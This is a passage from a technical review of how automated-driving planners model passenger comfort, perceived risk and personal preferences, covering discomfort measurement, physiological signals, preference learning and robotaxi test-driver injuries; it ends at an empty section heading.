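An earlier regression by the same group can't distinguish the two stops because it doesn't include the speed of approach. It predicts a rating from 0 to 10 using the smallest gap, how hard the other car brakes, and the driver's sex and years of driving. Halving the gap adds 1.7 points. The group fitted the regression to cars merging on a motorway, so applying it to a stationary car goes beyond the situation it was fitted to.

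However, the ordinary squared-acceleration term is also 3.3 times higher for the late stop (75 against 22.5). This example alone gives an engineer no reason to add a perceived-risk term. The case for adding one depends on situations where the car moves the same way but people feel differently.

### Adding uncertainty

He et al. describe a car driving 50 metres behind another, both at 60 km/h. A formula based only on closing speed gives no risk because the gap isn't closing, but someone in the following car knows that the leader could brake. Their model, PCAD, starts from the change in velocity the car would need to get off a collision course. It then adds an imaginary velocity that brings the two vehicles together, to represent sudden braking or swerving, and gives the result more weight at higher speeds. PCAD generally predicted people's ratings better than three other models on two datasets,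 but it took longer to compute, which is a drawback in a planner.

In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) later predicted perceived risk more accurately with a neural network. They showed 2,164 people short clips of motorway driving and asked how dangerous the worst moment of each was. From 141,628 ratings they estimated how risk rose and fell during each event. On events it hadn't seen, the network's typical error was 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.62 for PCAD. The network was predicting these estimated curves rather than moment-by-moment ratings, and the participants were watching videos at home, in no danger. But the method of estimating the curves worked fairly well when checked against continuous ratings from 25 people in a simulator.

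Two of the clips show why a planner shouldn't penalise only the worst moment. Close following and a car braking ahead had similar peaks, at 5.4 and 5.1. Averaged over the clip, close following was still 5.4, but braking was only 2.8 because the fear passed quickly.

### Reporting discomfort by hand

Researchers record such changes directly by giving passengers a handset with a spring-loaded trigger. Passengers squeeze harder as they become more uncomfortable and let go when the feeling passes. The version used in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) takes sixty readings a second on a scale from 0 to 100, and people can use it without taking their eyes off the road.

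Beggiato and colleagues tested 28 people in a stationary simulator, then again a year later. In both years, the car approached a truck going 80 km/h at a speed of 100 km/h. The first year, the car began braking 12.5 metres from the truck and came within 9.2 metres. The second year, it began at 6 metres and came within 2.7. Both times it slowed to the truck's speed as the gap shrank by 3.3 metres, so it must have braked about equally hard, at roughly 4.7 m/s². The two approaches would score almost the same on an objective made of acceleration and jerk, but participants reported substantially more discomfort during the closer one. The year between tests probably doesn't explain this, since average discomfort hardly changed on a city drive that was identical both times.

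People who reported more discomfort than others the first year tended to do so again. The rank correlation was 0.82 between the truck drives and 0.71 between the city drives. Beggiato and colleagues conclude that discomfort is a fairly stable trait. If so, a car could learn a regular passenger's sensitivity once and keep using it. But the correlations could also reflect stable habits in using the trigger. Seven people never pressed it during the first city drive, and four of them didn't press it a year later either. They may have felt fine throughout or been reluctant to complain.

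On the city drive, red traffic lights caused more discomfort than a car cutting in, probably because passengers couldn't tell whether the software had seen the light. Trust in automated cars, measured before the first drive, was the personal factor most closely related to discomfort.

Su and Jia (2024) used a similar device in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, giving 20 people a pressure-sensitive button during 100 minutes of rides in a moving simulator. Eighteen were more uncomfortable when the car followed another vehicle closely than when it drove on an open road. Moving to the right was generally worse than moving to the left, perhaps because participants sat on the left and could see less of the traffic on the other side. Discomfort also rose when the car stopped correctly for pedestrians, and Su and Jia suggest that the car reacted later than participants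 liked.

The "gentle" style was no more comfortable than the aggressive one, and the normal style was much better than both. But the gentle style changed lanes and turned more quickly than the normal one, and its 55 mph highway speed caused mild but persistent discomfort, so the result doesn't show that people dislike gentle driving. Everyone took the rides in the same order, so some of the differences may come from practice or fatigue.

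A trigger records only discomfort, so it can't show when people feel better than neutral. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, used a knob that runs from extremely uncomfortable (0) through neutral (5) to extremely comfortable (10). In their moving simulator, 32 people rode around a bend and stopped at a stop sign. The driving style was calm or dynamic, and a pedestrian crossed in some rides but not in others. Apart from the wait for the pedestrian, the car's motion was the same whether or not one crossed.

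With the calm style, the pedestrian made no significant difference to the lowest comfort rating, and some people said the timely stop increased their trust. But with the dynamic style, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort. This is the best evidence here that perceived safety needs its own term, because the car's acceleration could not account for the difference. The size of the effect is less certain, because before the last four rides the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, which may have made them more nervous.

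### Signals from the body

Few passengers would want to hold a trigger on every trip. Researchers have therefore looked for bodily signals that could replace it. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, aimed to detect discomfort automatically so that the car could change how it drives. No signal so far is specific to feeling unsafe:

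- Skin conductance rises when arousal activates the sweat glands. Some studies found that it tracked reported discomfort and others found no link. Motion sickness and mental workload raise it too, and the placement of the electrodes can change the result.
- Heart rate responds slowly. In He and colleagues' 2025 simulator data, it followed the estimated risk by about 2.5 seconds, and a higher peak in risk did not go with a higher peak in heart rate. Physical and mental effort also affect it.
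- Pupil size had the best timing in the same data. Pupils widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated risk rose, and after allowing for the delay the typical correlation was 0.79. But the match was statistically significant in only four of nine events, and wider pupils did not reliably mean greater risk. Pupils also react to light and mental workload.
- Brain blood flow can be measured by shining near-infrared light through the forehead. Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, tried this with 23 people in a simulator, and oxygen levels at the front of the brain rose along with the risk they reported. The signal is slow, and stray light, blood pressure and slipping sensors all disturb it.

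Cameras that read facial expressions did worse. Van Elburg and colleagues analysed 24 faces during the dynamic stop for the pedestrian, and 15 showed no reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, and fear was never the main expression. Training a planner on emotion scores therefore risks mistaking a calm or smiling face for approval.

### Calm and aggressive laps on a test track

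Siemens and Delft University of Technology tested skin conductance in a real car. *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics* (Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Siemens measurement car and an early trial with 23 people. In one example from the trial, comfort fell as the time to collision shortened, and skin conductance rose afterwards.

Scharringa (2025), in *Perceived Comfort and Safety in Automated Driving based on Physiological Signals*, analyses a larger experiment with 32 passengers aged 18 to 82. In a Wizard-of-Oz ride, an expert driver took each passenger through five scenarios: a pedestrian crossing, roadworks, a crossing with an obstructed view, a car cutting in and a car to follow. Each passenger rode two calm laps and two aggressive ones, and rated safety and comfort on five-step scales during the ride.

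A neural network using only skin conductance could tell a calm scenario from an aggressive one 88.6% of the time. But the aggressive laps reached sideways accelerations of up to 8 m/s², nearly four times the cap in Mo's planner, so an accelerometer could have distinguished them without any measurement of the passenger. When Scharringa compared rides within a single driving style, nearly all the links between skin conductance and ratings disappeared. The signal therefore gave little help in comparing fairly similar rides, which are mostly what a planner has to choose between.

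Predicting people's ratings was much harder. The table shows how often the network predicted the exact rating for people who weren't in its training data, compared with always guessing the most common rating.

| Question | Most common answer | Skin conductance | Vehicle motion | Motion and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How safe did you feel during the ride? | 38.7% | 30.3% | 39.4% | 42.2% |
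| How safe did you feel around the pedestrian, roadworks or vehicle? | 44.9% | 35.1% | 35.6% | 38.1% |
| How comfortable was the movement? | 35.3% | 28.8% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Predictions from vehicle data were therefore barely better than guessing, and were worse than guessing on the question about other road users. The comparison is slightly unfair because most answers were positive, and Scharringa balanced the training data so that the network would learn to recognise negative ones, which probably reduced its exact matches. If an answer one step away also counts as correct, predictions from vehicle motion were right 77 to 82% of the time, against 70 to 76% for guessing.

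Van Elburg and colleagues had more success with vehicle motion, which predicted participants' knob ratings to within 1.3 points out of 10 on average. But the participants all experienced the same few recorded movements, so the test data contained near copies of the training data. The two results are compatible, because motion may predict when people become less comfortable during a ride without predicting who will call the ride safe.

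Adjusting the network to each passenger improved its predictions considerably. With four pairs of calm and aggressive examples from a passenger, it predicted that person's exact answer from skin conductance 54 to 58% of the time. The same adjustment gave 49 to 57% using vehicle motion, so most of the improvement probably came from learning how each person uses the scale, and only a little from the finger sensor.

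### Feeding brain signals into the driving

*Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used passengers' brain signals to change what a simulated car did. Ten people aged 18 to 29, none with driving experience, watched the car deal with sudden braking ahead, a vehicle cutting in and a pedestrian crossing. They first pressed a key whenever they felt at risk, and the researchers trained a classifier to recognise the changes in brain blood flow that accompanied those moments.

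The car's software then learned to drive by trial and error. Whenever the classifier detected risk, a standard car-following formula took over and the software learned to imitate it. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on risky moments and on safe ones, was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Blood flow responds too slowly for emergency braking, so Zhang and colleagues used the signal mainly to speed up learning.

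The software learned faster when guided by the brain signals and drove with less jerk in all three scenarios. The safety results were mixed. When a vehicle cut in, the guided software kept a longer time to collision from the eleventh attempt on. In the other two scenarios it was safer only in the first ten attempts, after which the unguided software did as well or better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the guided software's excessive caution, such as braking suddenly while the pedestrian was still far away.

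The comparison also does not show what the brain signals contributed. The unguided software never had the car-following formula to imitate, so switching to that formula whenever the time to collision fell below a threshold might have worked equally well without a forehead sensor.

### The gap between felt and actual safety

A planner that minimises perceived risk could make passengers calmer without making them safer. Suppose a car meets an oncoming truck on a street lined with parked cars. Moving half a metre away from the truck reassures the passenger, who is watching it, but brings the car closer to any child about to step out from between the parked cars. If the objective gives enough weight to perceived risk and too little to hidden pedestrians, the planner will always move away from the truck.

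Scharringa's data suggest that passengers may overlook hidden dangers. Passengers' ratings and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the crossing with an obstructed view and the one with a clear view, even though the car approached the obstructed one 20 km/h faster in both driving styles. People on a closed track may have assumed that the organisers had made it safe, and 32 passengers are too few to rule out a small difference. Still, a planner that learned from these reactions would have received little signal to slow down where the view was blocked.

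A system might also reduce reported discomfort by increasing passengers' trust without driving any better. In the one-year study, people who trusted automated cars before the first city drive, when they had not yet seen how this car drove, reported less discomfort during it (a correlation of −0.53). Beggiato and colleagues sensibly suggest telling passengers that the car has detected a red light and is about to slow down. But a display that exaggerated what the car had detected would presumably calm them too, at least until something went wrong. *TRUCE-AV* (2025), a dataset paper on trust and comfort, notes that excessive trust can cause safety problems. The danger is greatest in cars that still rely on a person to take over, because someone who feels safe has less reason to watch the road.

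It would also be a mistake for the car to act on every fear a passenger has. Passengers in Su and Jia's simulator disliked it when the car drove slowly on the highway, and some were uneasy when it correctly gave way. A car that braked whenever its passenger tensed up could surprise the driver behind.

Engineers can reduce these problems by keeping collision risk in the objective, with hard limits, and using perceived risk only to choose among trajectories that are already safe enough. They would still need to check that the added term hadn't shifted risk to hazards the passenger doesn't notice. They could, for example, run the planner with and without the term on simulated streets with many hidden pedestrians and compare the number of collisions. Zhang's experiment came closest to such a test, but every hazard in it was in plain view.

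## Learning passengers' preferences from driving data and feedback

When an engineer adds a term for sickness or perceived safety to an objective, the term also needs a weight, which the engineer can choose or software can estimate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective that would explain recorded driving. In pairwise comparison, people say which of two rides is better, and software finds the weights that best predict their answers. In their usual form, both methods assign weights only to attributes that an engineer has already listed.

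### Working backwards from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a driver is roughly minimising some cost, but *Driving with Style* (2019) notes that many objectives can lead to the same driving. An objective whose weights are all zero fits any recording, because it makes every motion equally good. Drivers also make mistakes, so a method that requires an exact explanation of every choice will work poorly.

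During the 2010s most researchers turned to a maximum-entropy version, which treats the driver's choices as random but biased towards low-cost motions. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it for a planner with a finite set of candidate trajectories. With $n$ candidates, the driver picks number $k$ with probability

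$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(-c(k))}{\exp(-c(1)) + \dots + \exp(-c(n))}, \qquad c(k) = w \cdot f(k),$$

where $f(k)$ lists the attributes of candidate $k$ and $w$ their weights. A trajectory that costs one unit more than another is about 2.7 times less likely. Of all the probability distributions that match the driver's average attributes, this one has the highest entropy, which means that it assumes the least beyond those averages.

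A computer fits the weights by adjusting them until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. The acceleration weight goes up if the model's trajectories have more squared acceleration on average than the driver's, and down if they have less. The fit is complete when the averages match for every attribute.

Suppose a driver makes ten stops from 15 m/s, as in the earlier braking example, and uses three braking rates:

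| Braking rate (m/s²) | Time to stop (s) | $\int a^2\,dt$ | Number of stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.9 | 18 | 5 |
| 2.0 | 10.4 | 30 | 4 |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 60 | 1 |

Weights of 0.19 for time and 0.058 for squared acceleration reproduce these shares. The comfort weight is therefore about 0.31 times the time weight. With these weights, a planner free to use any rate would brake at about 1.3 m/s², compared with the driver's average of 1.8 m/s². The planner brakes more gently because it always picks the rate with the lowest weighted sum of time and squared acceleration, whereas under the model, the driver's harder stops count as lapses.

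In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied inverse reinforcement learning to individual driving styles. They wanted to spare users from tuning accelerations, gaps and lane-change speeds by hand. Instead, a user would drive the car for a while, and the software would fit a cost function to the recording. Using data from real drivers, they showed that such functions could reproduce different styles.

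### Asking which of two rides was better

People can often say which ride they liked better even if they couldn't demonstrate it. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ask people to choose between two trajectories, because an aggressive manoeuvre is hard to demonstrate and people find it hard to give a trajectory a numerical score.

The usual model of the answer is the maximum-entropy formula with just two candidates:

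$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c(A) - c(B)}}.$$

When the costs are equal, either answer is equally likely. The bigger the difference, the more predictable the answer.

Suppose a passenger experiences one stop at 1.2 m/s² and another at 2 m/s². The gentle stop takes 2.5 seconds longer and has 12 fewer units of squared acceleration. With a weight of 1 on time and $w$ on squared acceleration, the chance that the passenger prefers the gentle stop is $1/(1+e^{2.5-12w})$. The software starts with three possible values of $w$, all equally likely. After the passenger chooses the gentle stop, the software multiplies each value's probability by the chance of that choice under that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

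| Comfort weight $w$ | Best braking rate (m/s²) | Chance of choosing the gentle stop | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.1 | 11% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.15 | 1.8 | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 85% | 33% | 66% |

The average estimate of $w$ rises from 0.18 to 0.27. If the passenger gave the same answer again, the probability that $w$ is 0.35 would rise to about 86%. A real system updates all its weights together, usually by drawing thousands of samples.

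People's answers can reflect only what they experienced. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of simplified overhead videos of seven traffic scenarios, only to check that a script's rankings looked reasonable to people who had the same information as the script. Videos like these would be poor for estimating a comfort weight. A viewer can see that one car takes 2.5 seconds longer to stop but can't feel how much more softly it brakes, so the estimate of $w$ would probably be too low.

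### Choosing the next question

Passengers won't answer many questions, so each one should be informative. Sadigh and colleagues used "volume removal", choosing each question to rule out as many possible weights for the driving objective as they could, whichever answer the person gave. In simulated driving, this found the right objective faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. A question with two identical options gets the highest possible score, because the software can't predict the answer at all. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The person can't tell the difference, so the answer is nearly random.

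Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the information that the answer should provide. They take the software's uncertainty about the answer and subtract the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. A good question is therefore one that the software can't predict but the person can answer easily. Applied to the three possible weights in the example, before the passenger has answered anything, the two rules give these scores:

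| Braking rates compared (m/s²) | Volume-removal score | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.25 | 0.498 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 and 2.0 | 0.489 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 and 4.0 | 0.462 | 0.68 |

Volume removal ranks the questions in exactly the wrong order. It often works in practice only because the search tends to get stuck on another question before it reaches the useless one it ranks highest.

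Mo's planner, described earlier, still uses the older kind of rule to pick pairs of drives, excluding only pairs that are practically identical. The rule's flaw may not have done much harm with simulated passengers, who never hesitate or give a wrong answer, but real passengers would have more trouble answering.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when no remaining question is worth its cost. This suits passengers who don't want to answer questions on every ride. If the cost is high enough, the software asks nothing and keeps its default weights.

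Another way to learn more from each question is to ask about particular features of a ride as well as which ride was better. In a laboratory study of driving style, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) found that people preferred driving learned from both kinds of question to driving learned from comparisons alone.

### Cars that copy their drivers

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people using a steering wheel and pedals in the CARLA simulator. Each person drove four one-kilometre routes several times, and the group drove for 55 hours in total. The researchers summarised driving style with ten indicators, such as time to collision and how often the driver changed lanes. They calculated a similarity score that reaches 1 when two sets of drives have the same distribution of indicators. Repeated drives by the same person scored 0.94 on average,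 and drives by different people scored 0.68.

Dong and colleagues personalise a car by fine-tuning a network that can already drive. A second network converts any trajectory into the ten indicators, and the fine-tuning brings the car's indicators closer to the driver's. This raised the average similarity between car and driver from 0.665 to 0.680, which is only about as high as the similarity between two different people.

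They also compared their method with alternatives:

| Method | How it learns | Similarity to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Estimates an objective from the drives | 0.659 |
| Preference learning | Learns from comparisons of trajectories | 0.680 |
| Cloning | Imitates the recorded motion directly | 0.681 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | Matches the ten indicators | 0.706 |

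The ranking is fragile because Dong's method scored 0.680 in the main experiment and 0.706 here, a bigger gap than that between inverse reinforcement learning and cloning. The score also favours methods that train on the indicators used to calculate it. It measures resemblance, so it can't show which method passengers would like best.

In a separate test, the 50 participants preferred the personalised car to the original 76% of the time on one route and 72% on the other. However, fine-tuning had also raised the car's general driving score from 58 to 70 out of 100, so they may have preferred it because it drove better overall rather than because it suited them individually. Comparing each person's car with one fine-tuned for somebody else would separate the two explanations.

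*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also takes each driver's background into account. Thirty people drove through 20 CARLA scenarios, including overtaking, merging and vehicles cutting in, and filled in a questionnaire about their driving history and usual reasons for driving. The software learned to link each person's questionnaire to their driving, and could then adapt the car to someone from the questionnaire alone.

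Ten evaluators compared the car's driving with recordings of four drivers and rated the resemblance from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for the two drivers whose recordings the researchers used to train the car's driving, and 7.8 and 8.0 for the two they left out. An older method scored between 3.5 and 6.2. This is a good result for a questionnaire, but four drivers are too few to show how often it would misjudge someone.

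### Requests in plain words

Wang and colleagues also let people ask for a driving style, either directly or with a hint such as "I'm tired". They wrote nine instructions for each scenario. A large language model turned each instruction into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and limits on things like acceleration. Experts checked the results, and the researchers then trained the car on these objectives.

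On the Bench2Drive benchmark, the car responded to instructions about driving style, averaging 7.7 m/s after aggressive instructions and 6.2 m/s after conservative ones. Its efficiency score was 18.8% higher with the aggressive instructions, while the score of the network it started from differed by 3.7%.

It is less clear whether passengers would have been more comfortable. The conservative instructions raised the comfort score from 21.6 to 34.6, but *Comfortably Stuck* found that this score mostly measures time spent standing still, and the conservative trips took 47 seconds instead of 27. Average acceleration fell only from 6.0 to 5.3 m/s². Both figures, if realistic, are more than twice the level that participants in the Delft motion-platform tests called terrible. The comfort term only checks whether steering and acceleration stay within limits, so it doesn't measure how far they are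 from those limits.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, try to work out what passengers want even when they don't ask. They collected 1,120 trip descriptions from 226 adults, covering what passengers would say, feel and do. A language model added an altered copy of each description for training. Their system first uses a description to infer the passenger's goal, urgency, condition, preference and risk tolerance. It then chooses a destination and an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style.

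In one example, a passenger says she feels nauseous and wishes the car would slow down or stop. The system directs the car to a safe roadside spot and chooses the conservative style. In another, a mother holding a one-month-old baby urgently needs to reach a hospital. The system again chooses the conservative style, although urgency alone would suggest driving faster.

The system chose the right driving style for 85% of 240 real descriptions held out of training, compared with 61% before training. Its accuracy depended heavily on the information it received about the situation. Given only the passenger's words, it got 51% of destinations and styles right. Details about the passenger's background, mood, behaviour and any emergency raised this to 59%, and a written summary of the scenario raised it to 83%. But in the nausea example, the summary already includes the passenger's severe motion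 sickness. A real car would have to infer this from cameras and microphones, so its accuracy would probably be lower.

Three styles are also too few to describe most people's tastes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that two passengers who both want "aggressive" driving may disagree about following distance or overtaking.

A language model can adjust the weights more finely. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system, tested in simulation, in which a passenger can say "I am feeling dizzy". The language model rates the importance of each term from 1 to 10, then describes the proposed change in everyday language. The car applies the change only after the passenger agrees. Confirmation is useful because dizziness could call for slower cornering, softer braking or a stop.

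### A passenger with a sharp limit

Mo and colleagues tested preference learning on three simulated passengers, each with a formula that produces an "emotion score" throughout the drive. Alice's score depends only on speed. Bob's rises with speed but falls with acceleration and sickness. Zoey's also rises with speed, but it drops sharply if her symptoms reach 1 on the MISC scale. Each passenger has versions with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, making nine scenarios.

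The software has no access to these formulas. It receives only comparisons showing which of two drives had the higher average score, and uses them to set weights for speed, acceleration and sickness. In each scenario it learned from 256 drives of up to a minute each, so a real passenger might have to spend more than four hours in the car to provide as much data. The average score over four test drives improved in seven of the nine scenarios.

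Some of these improvements are weak. For Alice with low susceptibility, only one of the four test drives improved, though by enough to raise the average. The weights can also be a poor description of the passenger. Bob's sickness weight was 0.81 with low susceptibility and 0.03 with high susceptibility. The acceleration weight was much larger in the second case, and gentler driving also reduces sickness, so different sets of weights could explain similar choices.

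Zoey, who was highly susceptible, had the worst result. Her symptoms stayed below 1 in three test drives, but in the fourth they reached 1.08 and remained at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds. Her average score over the four drives fell from 0.75 to −33.

The learned objective couldn't represent how much this mattered to Zoey. Its sickness term rises steeply as symptoms go from 0.75 to 1, but with the weight the software had learned, the whole rise counts against a drive only about as much as driving at 18 m/s instead of 25. For Zoey, crossing the limit outweighs everything good about the drive. The comparisons didn't show this because they recorded only which drive was better. A drive that scored −135 would have been recorded as a loss, just like one that scored slightly below average. Mo and colleagues note that their method doesn't make Zoey's limit a constraint. Adding one would help, but the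 car would first have to learn where the limit was.

Adding more attributes didn't reliably help either. The researchers repeated the experiment once without the sickness term and once without the acceleration term. Each simpler version scored highest in four scenarios, while the full version scored highest in only one. Sickness and acceleration rise and fall together, so the software may have needed more data to tell their effects apart. Adding an attribute to an incomplete objective can therefore make the weights harder to learn.

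### Attributes that nobody listed

Leaving an attribute out can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose the driver who made the ten stops moves to a neighbourhood with more hidden crossings. Hard stops rise from 10% to 20% and the gentlest ones fall from 50% to 40%. The formula contains only time and acceleration, so the fitted comfort weight drops from 0.31 to 0.21, and the planner brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 1.3. The driver's taste hasn't changed, but with no attribute for poor visibility, inverse reinforcement learning fits the hard stops caused by surprise as if they were caused by impatience.

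The way researchers choose attributes can also cause omissions. Dong and colleagues kept the ten indicators that differed most between drivers. This is a sensible way to tell drivers apart, but an attribute that nearly everyone cares about equally would score low and might be left out.

One response is to have software propose the attributes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) says that they can come from engineers, a learned model or a language model that reads a description of the task. A language model would probably suggest motion sickness if asked what passengers care about. This could correct an oversight, but someone would still need a way to measure motion sickness. The paper assumes that a list of candidate attributes already exists.

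Another approach is to identify which attributes the demonstrations give little information about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, reason that people keep an attribute steady across demonstrations if they are controlling it. If it varies widely, the demonstrations may not show what they want. Their robot describes in words which attributes remain uncertain and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and in a user study with a robot arm, this method recovered the intended objective better than asking random questions did.

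A car could use the same idea to ask about a following distance that varies from drive to drive, though it would first have to account for traffic. The method works less well for motion sickness. Drivers rarely get sick, so their driving gives little evidence of which motions would make them ill as passengers, and another demonstration wouldn't help.

Plain language lets passengers mention things that aren't on any list, but the planner may have no way to act on them. For example, the objective in Martinez-Baselga's system has no term for motion sickness. If a passenger reports feeling dizzy, the language model can raise the weights on acceleration and steering, but these terms are poor proxies for sickness because they don't single out the slow motions that cause it.

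### Learning from corrections

Copying a person's driving assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive, but several experiments described earlier contradict this. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the assumption by learning from the corrections drivers make while the car controls its own speed.

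When a driver presses the accelerator or brake, the software records the resulting speed. To allow for a late reaction, it applies the correction up to three seconds earlier on the road. To allow for overreaction, it averages the car's planned speed and the driver's. If the planned speed was 50 km/h and the driver sped up to 60, the car will aim for about 55 at that place next time. If the driver speeds up to 60 again, it will then aim for 57.5. The changes apply only where the driver intervened, because an earlier study found that people corrected the car in particular bends and not in every similar one.

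In a simulator test with 43 regular users of driver-assistance systems, drivers were significantly more satisfied and intervened less often than with the ordinary version. This is more direct evidence than a similarity score because the people who used the system said whether they liked it.

A robotaxi passenger has no pedals, however, and would need some other way to correct the car. The method also adjusts the speed only where the driver intervenes, so it would change nothing for people who are uncomfortable but don't report it. Some of the participants who never pressed the trigger in Beggiato's study may have been such people.

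### Who judged the results

| Study | Source of the preferences | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 50 drivers in a simulator | Similarity score; 50 people chose between the personalised and original cars |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 drivers in a simulator | Benchmark scores; ten people rated resemblance |
| Mo and colleagues | Three simulated passengers | The simulated passengers' own formulas |
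| Luo and colleagues | Written descriptions from 226 people | Agreement with labels that the participants had reviewed; simulated driving |
| Schwager and colleagues | Corrections by drivers in a simulator | Satisfaction and corrections of 43 drivers |

None of these studies put passengers in a real automated car that had learned their preferences. Schwager and colleagues observe that most earlier work on personal driving styles also tested how well the software copied a driver, without measuring whether the driver was satisfied. The results show that software can learn to drive in recognisably different ways and can often match a label, but they provide little evidence of how much better a passenger would feel.

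Mo's method would have a problem in a real car because it needs to measure the passenger's emotion continuously, which the cameras in van Elburg's experiment could not do reliably. If the emotion scores are wrong, the method will learn the wrong weights even if it chooses its comparisons well.

### Keeping safety out of the learned part

A mistake in learned preferences should at worst make the ride unpleasant, not cause a crash. Mo and colleagues therefore keep the weight on collision risk fixed and learn only how to divide the remaining weight among speed, acceleration and motion sickness. A supervisor in their system then separately checks each plan. The full system had no collisions in 2,304 learning drives or 1,188 test drives.

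Martinez-Baselga and colleagues split the collision penalty into two parts. The language model can change the penalty for small risks, but not the very large penalty that applies once the predicted chance of a collision exceeds about 5%. A passenger in a hurry can therefore make the car somewhat bolder, but only about small risks.

Wang and colleagues let passengers' instructions have more influence. An aggressive request can change the weight on safety and the time to collision that the car treats as acceptable. In emergency-braking scenarios, aggressive instructions lowered the driving score for one driver's profile from 95 to 84, although the scores for three other drivers fell by less than two points. Experts had reviewed the objectives before training, which should prevent the worst mistakes, but the passenger's wishes can still affect the safety margin.

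A separate safety check can also make the ride worse. When Mo's planner failed to find a solution or the supervisor took over, the car sometimes exceeded its comfort limits. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit. Under the assumption used earlier, tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 7.8 m/s², so a real car would have skidded. Mo and colleagues say the backup systems must obey the same limits as the planner before anyone uses them in a real vehicle.

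Passengers can get different safety margins even with the same weight on collision risk. The highly susceptible versions of Alice and Bob had the same collision weight, but the software put 97% of Alice's preference weight on speed. The supervisor then had to intervene in 4.3% of time steps for Alice and 0.6% for Bob, and the shortest time to collision in each drive averaged 1.6 seconds for Alice and 3.8 seconds for Bob. To give every passenger the same minimum margin, engineers would have to set that minimum directly.

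## Evidence from robotaxis and driver-assistance systems in use

In most of the experiments, a researcher, a recording or a trained driver made the car brake. Cars on public roads also brake for debris that isn't there, and some people ride in them for whole shifts. Records of what happens to those people are patchy, but they include injuries, which no experiment on comfort would risk causing.

### Injuries to test drivers

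In late August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported on injuries to robotaxi test drivers, using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Test drivers sit behind the wheel while the software drives and take over if it fails. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, describes whiplash and sprains from hard braking and sudden manoeuvres in 2024 and 2025. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), says TechCrunch counted 16 injuries at a Waymo contractor and up to eight at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and that the injuries did not come from collisions.

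The contractor, Transdev, reported 11 injuries in 2025, which leaves about five for 2024. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (2026) links the rise to Waymo's expansion into new cities, which added test miles, so the increase doesn't show that the cars braked more harshly.

The hard stops had several causes:

- **False detections.** Zoox drivers told of repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. In at least two Waymo cases the car braked hard for no clear reason. After another unexplained stop, a driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days.
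- **Shutdowns.** In what the drivers call a "nogo" event, the whole automated system shuts down because of an internal fault and the car stops suddenly.
- **Real hazards.** SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a Waymo car that braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work.

Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles of testing. If Waymo's cars had driven 20 million of their miles in the same two years, 16 injuries would be less than one per million miles. But a count of injuries doesn't show how often a hard stop only frightened someone or hurt them for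 a moment. The published accounts also don't give braking rates, so engineers can't compare these stops with the levels that people in the laboratory tests called terrible.

Test drivers are also imperfect stand-ins for passengers. They spend far longer in the cars, and they ride with software that the company is still testing, often in modified Toyota Highlanders rather than the vehicles that carry the public. But test drivers are watching the road, so the same stop could do more harm to a passenger bent over a phone.

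### Whether a better comfort term would have helped

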